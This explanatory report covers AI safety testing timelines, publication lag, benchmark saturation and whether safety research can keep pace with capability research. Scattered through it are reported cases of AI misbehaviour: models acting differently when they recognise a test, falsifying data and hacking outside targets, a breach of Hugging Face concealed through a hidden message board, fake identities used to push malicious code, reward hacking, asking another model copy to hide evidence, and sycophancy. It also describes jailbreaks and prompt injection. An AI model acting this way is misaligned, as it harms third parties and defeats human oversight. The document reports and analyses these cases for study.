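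Finally, testers have to repeat their work on the version that customers will get. METR received a second checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 7 November, and on 11 November OpenAI confirmed that it was the final one. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published on the 19th. Almost all of the results in the report date from after the warning, so METR collected them in at most one week of the two-week evaluation.

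Safeguards need retesting in the same way. Before the release of GPT-5.5, UK AISI took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards for many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. But UK AISI could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

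Building new tests is the slowest part of safety testing. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and gave no formal assessment, because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Many existing benchmarks are now too easy for models. METR needed harder tasks, and a longer testing period would have helped only if METR had used it to write them.

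METR now saves time by relying more on the developer. It based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR's own tests supplemented this. That is probably a sensible use of 10 business days, but it makes the assessment less independent.

None of METR's corrections changed its conclusion that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement, because the model was still far from having the abilities that worried METR. Two weeks of testing can be enough for such a model, but for a model close to having those abilities, a threefold error from a poor scaffold could determine whether the company needs new safeguards before release.

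### Models that recognise the test

Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. During Apollo's three days of testing GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at a high effort setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. Astra seldom misbehaved. In one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider such low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model showed high test awareness and the testing period was short.

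Anthropic has seen a similar rise. Its reviewers used tools that read a model's internal activity and found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic has not published how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

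Testers who suspect that a model is behaving differently because of the test have to build a more realistic version and compare the two, which they can rarely do in a few days. UK AISI put GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises in which it appeared to have internet access. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often raised the possibility that the exercise was a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it, so it might not have attacked real targets. UK AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the results.

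### The Hugging Face breach

Testing a model shortly before release makes less sense if the model can do significant harm earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal tests and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, hundreds of AI agents coordinated the attack through a hidden message board and worked together to conceal it.

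Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems, the earliest in April. It blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, which had left the test systems connected to the internet. At that average rate of about one incident in 47,000 runs, an outside tester with time for 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents.

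Outside testers can cause incidents too. Ticong reports that UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. One agent invented identities and used them to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, but a human reviewer for the project rejected it.

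Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued after the Hugging Face breach that release is "just no longer the important barrier for harm". Hobbhahn thinks that a capable model with bad goals will already do damage during training or internal tests, and that outsiders should therefore test models at those stages.

The Hugging Face case is strong evidence that Hobbhahn is right about harm that a model does without being asked. The argument is weaker for misuse, because a criminal can't jailbreak a model that only the developer's staff can reach. The flaw UK AISI found in GPT-5.5 thus became much more dangerous on the day of release. Developers therefore need to test early for harm that a model does unasked, and to test the final safeguards against misuse.

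### Testing during training and inside the company

METR had already tried to account for models that outsiders can't see. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use 60 days before release, and projected the growth in time horizons six months ahead. Its worst case for April 2026 was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, measured in June 2026, was lower, at 11.3 hours, though that measurement is unreliable.

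But a projection of capabilities can't show how a model behaves inside a company. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated or concealed misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught these. If a future model had far fewer incidents, it might be better behaved or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators couldn't tell which from an ordinary pre-release test and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

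After the breach, OpenAI began monitoring all use of GPT-6 Astra with software tools, including in training and tests, and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. It also built a test based on the breach that gives a model a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. UK AISI, which also based its exercises on recent incidents, had seen Astra go out of bounds in 12% of runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet. The two tests used different set-ups, and a model can evidently pass one and fail the other.

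On 22 September 2026, OpenAI announced that outside groups could assess its models during training as well as before launch. It was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, notes that the company did not name a partner or give a date or terms of access. Ten days earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish, but the announcement mentioned work in OpenAI's offices only as a possibility for the most sensitive cases.

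Anthropic had already named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner and will pay it at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest customer for Anthropic's coding tool, so it has two commercial reasons not to upset the company it is evaluating. Anthropic acknowledged that the money should come from pooled or government funds, but no such funds exist yet. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free access to their models.

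*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

The first embedded assessment of an AI company took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

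Neither visit was longer than the time METR had with GPT-5, but the evaluators could examine more. A tester connecting from outside can find out whether a model is able to disable a monitor in a simulation, but needs access to the company to find out whether the company's real monitor covers all of its agents and whether anyone reads the alerts.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a way to take serious concerns to the company's board. Evaluators who stayed with the same company would not have to start again with every model, and could follow a model from its early checkpoints onwards. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* likewise proposes studying the company as well as the model, including the company's internal incidents and whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught.

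Developers may worry that evaluators will learn trade secrets or find something that exposes the company to a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues think that vetting, supervision and agreed rules on redaction can address most of these concerns, as in other industries. Finding enough evaluators may be harder. METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks, and continuous assessment of several companies would take many times as much staff time.

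### Who can hold a model back

Governments have begun to influence when models are released. According to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026, at the US government's request. General release was to follow within weeks. OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but did not want it to become normal, arguing that it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend against cyberattacks. Such a preview gives testers extra weeks with a nearly final model while few people can misuse it.

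A developer can also hold back its own model. OpenAI reports that it restricted internal use of GPT-6 Astra at first, and that it paused any work with the model that did not meet the new safeguards until that work complied. But OpenAI itself set those rules and judged whether Astra was ready, and no outside tester could have stopped it from releasing the model regardless.

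## How long do safety findings take to be published and used?

Most researchers can't test a model until its developer puts it on sale. By the time they have run their experiments, written them up and found somewhere to publish, the developer has often released a successor. People looking for published studies of current AI systems therefore often find studies of older ones.

### How far behind the best model are published tests?

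*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used an AI model to help select 18,574 papers from a catalogue of research published between January 2022 and April 2026. Each paper tested a named language model on a practical task. The study compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. In the median paper, the tested model was 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general measure of model capability, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year.

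The papers cover medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about alignment research. Many alignment researchers work at AI companies and can study a model before its release, and they often post preprints instead of waiting for a journal. Both should narrow their gap. But outside researchers who need to study a model's internals can use only models with published weights, which trail the best models. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model scored about the same as the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

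### What a ten-point gap means

Epoch AI borrowed the method behind its index from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. It treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose one model gets 50% on an easy benchmark and another gets 50% on a hard one. If models that took both show that the hard benchmark is 20 points more difficult, the second model is 20 points more capable, even though the two never took the same test.

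Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so scores are meaningful only when compared between models. Even then, small differences don't mean much. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 points, while Mantell and Stewart's newsletter lists it at 166. The model itself may not have changed, because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores when new results come in.

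A gap of 10.45 points is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so the gap is about nine months of progress. Before that, the best score rose by 6 points a year, and the same gap would have taken 21 months to close. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the best model available had about four times the time horizon of the model in the median paper.

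The gap could have widened even if researchers had not become slower, because the best models began improving faster. If researchers had always tested models nine months behind the best, the gap would have been 4.5 points when the best score was rising by 6 points a year and 10.5 points when it was rising by 14. Gringras and Salahshoor do not try to separate this effect from slow publishing or from the cost of using the best models.

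The size of the gap is also uncertain, because fewer than a fifth of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full give the date of the test. For the rest, they assumed that researchers ran the test 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead lowers the median gap to 3.83 points, while assuming no delay raises it to 14.84, which is roughly the gap on the day a paper comes out.

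In the 746 usable papers that stated a date, the median was only 3.52 points, or about three months of progress at the recent rate. Researchers who report the date may be more careful to test a recent model, so this median is probably too low for the whole literature. Many papers identify the model only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor count as GPT-3.5. Guessing the version from the paper's date instead lowers the overall median to about 9 points.

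Some papers were much further behind than the median. GPT-4o was still the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026. It has about 129 points, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released that March, has almost 159.

### How old are the models in published studies?

Other audits measure the lag directly in days or months. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old at publication, about as long as Alder 2 went without a working filter.

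Preprints tested much more recent models than journal articles did, with a median age of 56 days compared with 395. But in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were 455 to 722 days old. Iacono chose the 40 studies for variety and coded them alone, so they illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is.

In a much larger audit, covering medicine, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) mapped 11,628 records and could date the newest model named in 5,775 of them. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* reports that the average age of these models at publication rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026.

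Some of this increase was unavoidable. ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023, so nobody could have published a study of a two-year-old version. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore calculated that the average age would have reached almost 33 months if medical researchers had kept studying the same mix of model families as in 2023. By moving to newer models, researchers avoided a little over half of the ageing.

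Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies, were also the most out of date. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with 3 months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the gap more to the choice of model than to the length of the trials. They found that 62% of randomised trials studied a model family that its developer had stopped updating, while trials of current families were no further behind than other studies.

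That explanation is not fully convincing. If a team started a trial with GPT-3.5 when it was current and took two years to finish, its study would count as a test of a discontinued family because the trial was slow. The comparison of current families also includes only 22 trials. Still, Bin Tareaf and colleagues usefully suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through.

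Scientists seem to be switching models faster than they used to. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, while use of those released in 2023 peaked after about a year and a half. Part of the difference arises because the data end in 2025, too early to show a 2023 model peaking after four years. But Trišović found the same trend after accounting for the models' age. Scientists could still be falling behind even if they are switching sooner, because the best models have also improved faster.

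### Which findings go out of date?

Old studies can still be useful, depending on what they examined. Iacono expects findings about what a model can do, how it ranks against others or how often it refuses a request to become outdated quickly. Findings about patterns of error vary in how long they last, because a pattern may persist even when the score changes. Findings about people, such as how much students trust a chatbot, often last longer. Iacono has not tested these proposals.

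A finding that a model can do something tends to remain useful for safety longer than a finding that it can't. A 2024 study that found a model unable to plan a cyberattack provides little evidence about the models of 2026. If the study had found that the model could do it, researchers would have good reason to expect the same of later models, unless the developer had done something to prevent it.

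An explanation of why a model behaves as it does can remain useful after that model is out of date. For example, people who rate answers tend to prefer those that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree. This explanation still applies wherever a developer trains on such ratings, although the exact rate of flattery in a model from 2023 is now mostly of historical interest. Methods can also remain useful, since researchers can test each new model with a good procedure for finding hidden goals.

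Some scores are hard to interpret even when they are new, because they depend on the test set-up. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a model works out unfamiliar games. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports a score of 62.7% with its standard software in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If a paper reported only one of these scores without describing the set-up, a later researcher who got the other might conclude that the model had changed.

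Authors often make the problem worse by stating conclusions about AI in general when they tested particular models. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts do this. For example, if GPT-4o gave the wrong diagnosis in a third of cases in May 2025, the claim that "AI gives the wrong diagnosis in a third of cases" may already be false when the paper comes out. A claim that names the model and the date stays true.

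Iacono suggests rerunning a small, carefully chosen part of a study on a newer model, especially the difficult and safety-critical cases. Only 3 of the 40 studies had clearly updated their results with a successor model. Rerunning a study on the original model can be even harder, because companies withdraw old models. Of the 15 models named in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), ten were no longer available in August 2026. Without the old model, nobody can tell whether a different result comes from the new model or from a change in the test.

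### How quickly do tests wear out?

Tests, like results, go out of date. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to become saturated within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so highly that their scores no longer distinguish between them.

Three tests show the recent pace. Humanity's Last Exam contains difficult questions from many academic subjects. Its 8% score in the table comes from the paper that introduced the test (Phan et al., 2025), and its latest score comes from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, and henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that the model also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects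 and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Its latest score also comes from Anthropic's announcement.

| Test | Best score near launch | Latest score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2%, using tools (November 2026) | 22 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 98%, revised version (September 2026) | 14 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 13 |

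Only FrontierMath Tier 4 is saturated. The first and last scores are not perfectly comparable, because Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in between and tools help with the exam, but these changes can't explain increases this large.

Under the formula behind the ECI, a test can go from almost impossible to almost useless over a narrow range of ECI points. On practice papers for AIME, an American school mathematics competition, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with about 134 points scored 9%, and GPT-5, with about 150, scored 91%. Those 16 points cover most of the range in which the test is informative. At 14 points a year, the best models cross that range in about 14 months. A typical journal article in Iacono's sample appeared 13 months after the newest model it covered, so some articles will report scores on a test that is no longer informative about the best models.

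Near the top of the scale, even a large improvement in capability barely raises the score. The slope of the curve at a score p is α × p × (1 − p), which is about 13 times smaller at 98% than at 50%. An increase in capability that would raise a score from 50% to 55% would raise a score of 98% by only about 0.4 points.

Saturation is a particular problem for tests of dangerous capabilities. A low score on such a test is evidence that a model can't do much harm. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, so the test can't measure how much more dangerous the next model is. Developers then have to use a harder test or rely on safeguards instead.

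Researchers can make tests that last longer, but these take more work. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) describes a set of 68 mathematical problems that were all unsolved in August 2026, so a model can't have learned the answers from its training data. Tests based on ordinary work also leave models more room to improve. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of the models met the standard the organisation expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

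New tests can have faults of their own. When Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

### Responsible-AI papers from 2015 to 2022

After a safety finding is published, developers still need time to put it to use. The largest study of this step is *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024), which followed 1,747 papers published between 2015 and 2022 on topics such as fairness, privacy and explainability. Papers that were taken up reached code repositories in about 1 year and patents in up to 8 years.

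Septiandri and colleagues used software to score how closely 174,705 abstracts matched a list of keywords and kept the top 1%, so the number of papers depends on that cutoff and does not measure how much responsible-AI research there was. The 8-year delay is about the longest the data could contain, because both the papers and the patents end in 2022.

Reaching a code repository is a weak sign that a paper is being used, because researchers often publish code with their own papers and others may never run it. Septiandri and colleagues also found that only a small subset of the papers reached a patent or a repository.

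The study is best read as history because it covers the years before most people had used a chatbot and includes little work on whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

### Six safety findings and what happened to them

The histories of individual findings give a better idea of current practice. Three of the six below are techniques, all from Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles, so that people no longer had to label harmful answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that check users' messages and the main model's answers, and block dangerous material. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) tested alignment auditing, in which investigators search a model for hidden goals. Researchers trained a model to have such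 a goal, and three of four teams found it.

The other three are problems. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) measured it in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task properly. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. The programmer Simon Willison named it in September 2022, after people had used it on products built on GPT-3.

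| Finding | Described | Product affected or changed | Time between | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Anthropic releases Claude, March 2023 | 3 months | Anthropic published a new, much longer constitution in January 2026 |
| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | Anthropic uses them to protect Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 4 months | Anthropic described a cheaper version in January 2026 |
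| Alignment auditing | March 2025 | Anthropic publishes an alignment assessment with Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 2 months | Test awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Sycophancy | December 2022 | OpenAI withdraws a ChatGPT update, April 2025 | 28 months | OpenAI reported a large reduction with GPT-5 in August 2025, but not zero |
| Reward hacking | June 2016 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes code that only passes the tests, February 2025 | 8 years 8 months | In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested |
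| Prompt injection | September 2022 | Products were already vulnerable | None | In December 2025, OpenAI considered a complete solution unlikely |

The three techniques reached a product within about four months, as fast as the recent capability findings from Chinese companies. As in those cases, the company that wrote the papers also made the product. The table leaves out safety techniques that no company adopted.

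Anthropic also had a strong reason to adopt the classifiers. Its safety policy required better protection for models that might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 was such a model. It still had to make the classifiers practical first, because an early version refused too many harmless requests. In an automated test, the improved version blocked over 95% of the jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unprotected model, but it needed about 24% more computing power.

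Alignment auditing changed a product almost at once. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4 found that early versions were too willing to follow harmful instructions from the businesses that use the model, and the company largely corrected this before release. But auditors can use the same method on every new model only if the models behave normally while being watched, and the figure for Mythos 5.2 casts doubt on whether they do.

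### Why the problems outlasted the fixes

A company can adopt a safety technique within months and still have the problem it addresses years later, so the table gives both the time until a developer acts on a finding and the time until the problem is gone. Sycophancy, reward hacking and prompt injection were still problems as of the latest evidence.

Research on sycophancy was available, but a developer did not use it in time. Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's own opinions back to them, and they published their test questions. In 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* showed the behaviour in five leading AI assistants and traced part of it to people's preference for answers that match their views. OpenAI trained its 2025 update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later thought this had weakened its protection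 against sycophancy. Some of its testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Running an existing test would have helped more than doing further research before 2025. OpenAI added a sycophancy test to its checks afterwards.

Researchers had the longest warning about reward hacking. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI watched an AI system play a boat-racing game in which it earned points by hitting targets. It learned to circle through the same three targets repeatedly and never finished the race. Companies began selling models that had learned to program by reinforcement learning years later, so the safety lag was negative by the usual definition. Knowing about the problem early did not give developers a reliable way to write a scoring rule that a capable model can't exploit.

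Developers have since reduced reward hacking in particular models. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models took such shortcuts 65% less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks susceptible to them. But GPT-5.6 Sol's record a year later shows that a reduction in one model may not carry over to later models, especially those from another company.

Another approach limits the other misbehavior that can come with cheating, without stopping the cheating itself. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), Anthropic's researchers found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere. The technique is useful, but it doesn't solve the original problem for customers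 who want working code.

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one continuous text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from information. Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers largely fixed by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate the two.

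OpenAI's main early defence was to train models to prioritise instructions from more trusted sources. It published this method, called the instruction hierarchy, in April 2024 and used it in GPT-4o mini three months later, which is quick compared with the other cases in the table. The training made attacks harder, but models still sometimes follow planted instructions, and an attacker can keep trying.

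Success rates for such defences also go out of date quickly. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The filter in the Alder example might also have done well in its first paper and then failed a year later. Developers therefore also limit what a model can do after it reads untrusted content, for instance by requiring the user's approval before it sends an email or makes a payment.

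## Can safety research speed up as much as capability research?

AI companies increasingly use their own models to do research, and those models can work on safety as well as on capabilities. If the models sped up both equally, the safety lag would get shorter in months but would still span the same growth in capabilities. In the Alder example, the filter took nine months, during which the frontier's time horizon grew about 5.7-fold at a doubling time of 3.6 months. If both kinds of research went twice as fast, the filter would take four and a half months and the doubling time would be 1.8 months, so the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(4.5/1.8), again about 5.7. If only capability research went twice as fast, the filter would still take nine months, and the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(9/1.8), or 32.

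### How much faster capability research has become

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, conducting about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, training and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

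The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it is.

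Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump when Mythos arrived and then a return to the old pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely, so an outsider who follows only releases could easily miss it. METR relied most on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

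METR's guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that experiments need computing power too, and that a company whose researchers can suddenly run more experiments has every reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

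rate of software progress = k × labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45,

where k is a constant and labour includes the work of AI agents. With growth in experiment compute taken into account, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

This dispute matters because safety research will fall behind if both safety and capability researchers get better agents but only capability researchers get more computing power. Under the formula, a team with ten times the labour and the same computers works about 3.5 times as fast, while a team with ten times as much of both works ten times as fast.

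Individual researchers report a much larger speed-up than the overall figure. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, though METR treated this as very loose evidence. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but now try far more ideas.

The two figures may be compatible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers' labour has to speed up perhaps tenfold for overall progress to double. Capabilities grow through better methods and more training compute, so if training compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally in finding new methods, so labour alone would have to rise by the square of that speed-up,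 or 4 to 9 times. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, which brings the estimate to around 10, a figure Cotra calls very uncertain. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a human researcher worked, according to figures published by OpenAI and reported in 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026). Until June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the researchers worked. The median researcher used about $600 of AI output a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users used over $7,000.

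These numbers measure running time, so an agent that spends a day on a useless idea counts as much as one that finds something. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than the usage figures suggest. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs trained models.

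### Why some safety work has to wait

Some safety research can't start until the new model exists, and testers have to repeat the important tests on the final version. Capability researchers also have to wait, sometimes for weeks, for a large training run to finish. But they can start on the next model while others are still testing the current one.

METR's work on Anthropic shows how long the sequence can take even with unusually good access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had told the public in August that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR used figures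 in the private version of the same document to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed. At the recent pace, the frontier's time horizon doubles in about 113 days. Better AI agents could have helped METR analyse the data sooner, but they would have done less to shorten the time Anthropic needed to write its document or the two organisations needed to agree on redactions.

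Success is often harder to score in safety research than in capability research. An agent can try a hundred ways to make a model solve more mathematics problems, because a computer can count the correct answers. If it tries a hundred ways to remove hidden goals, good behaviour in a test could mean that it succeeded or that the model recognised the test. For example, when AI models designed evaluations in November, METR's staff had to judge the designs themselves, and none was good enough.

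### Serial time

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that safety research may run short of calendar time even if it has plenty of people. He supposes, as an example, that making an advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 can be divided into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four parts that each take 25 years no matter how many people are hired, because each step within a part depends on the one before.

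If advanced AI is 26 years away, the four long parts can finish with a year to spare. A project that brings advanced AI forward by two years would leave them a year short, so it does more harm than good even if it completes all 900 person-years of the other work. Soares made up the numbers, but he expected serial time to be scarce in practice, especially for theoretical work that depends on finding the right concepts. Work that examines the parts of a model one by one is easier to divide among people.

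The argument depends on nobody being able to shorten the chain. Hiring can't shorten it, since a thousand extra people don't make one person think faster, but AI might, since it can run through a line of thought in far less time than a person needs. Cotra compares the present speed-up to a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside. At that rate, Soares's 25 years would take two and a half years of outside time.

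For that to work, AI would have to be good at the theoretical part of safety research, where nobody has a reliable way to score the results. The plan is also somewhat circular. If the purpose of the 25 years of theory is to make advanced AI trustworthy, people would have to trust the AI's theory before they had finished the work that justifies trusting it. They could avoid this if checking a theory were much easier than finding it, or if a weaker, safer AI could do the work, but neither is certain.

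### An illustration with Amdahl's law

Even a very large speed-up of most of a job leaves the rest to be done at the old pace. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this point in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a share f of the work can't go faster and the rest goes s times faster, the whole job goes

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times faster.

Suppose a safety project and a capability project each used to take 100 days, and AI makes all the compressible work ten times faster. Suppose also that 30% of the safety project and 10% of the capability project are incompressible, though these shares are invented for illustration. In the safety project, 30 days stay the same and the other 70 shrink to 7, so it takes 37 days and runs 2.7 times faster. The capability project takes 10 + 9 = 19 days, which is 5.3 times faster. The capability team can therefore finish almost two projects in the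 time the safety team needs for one.

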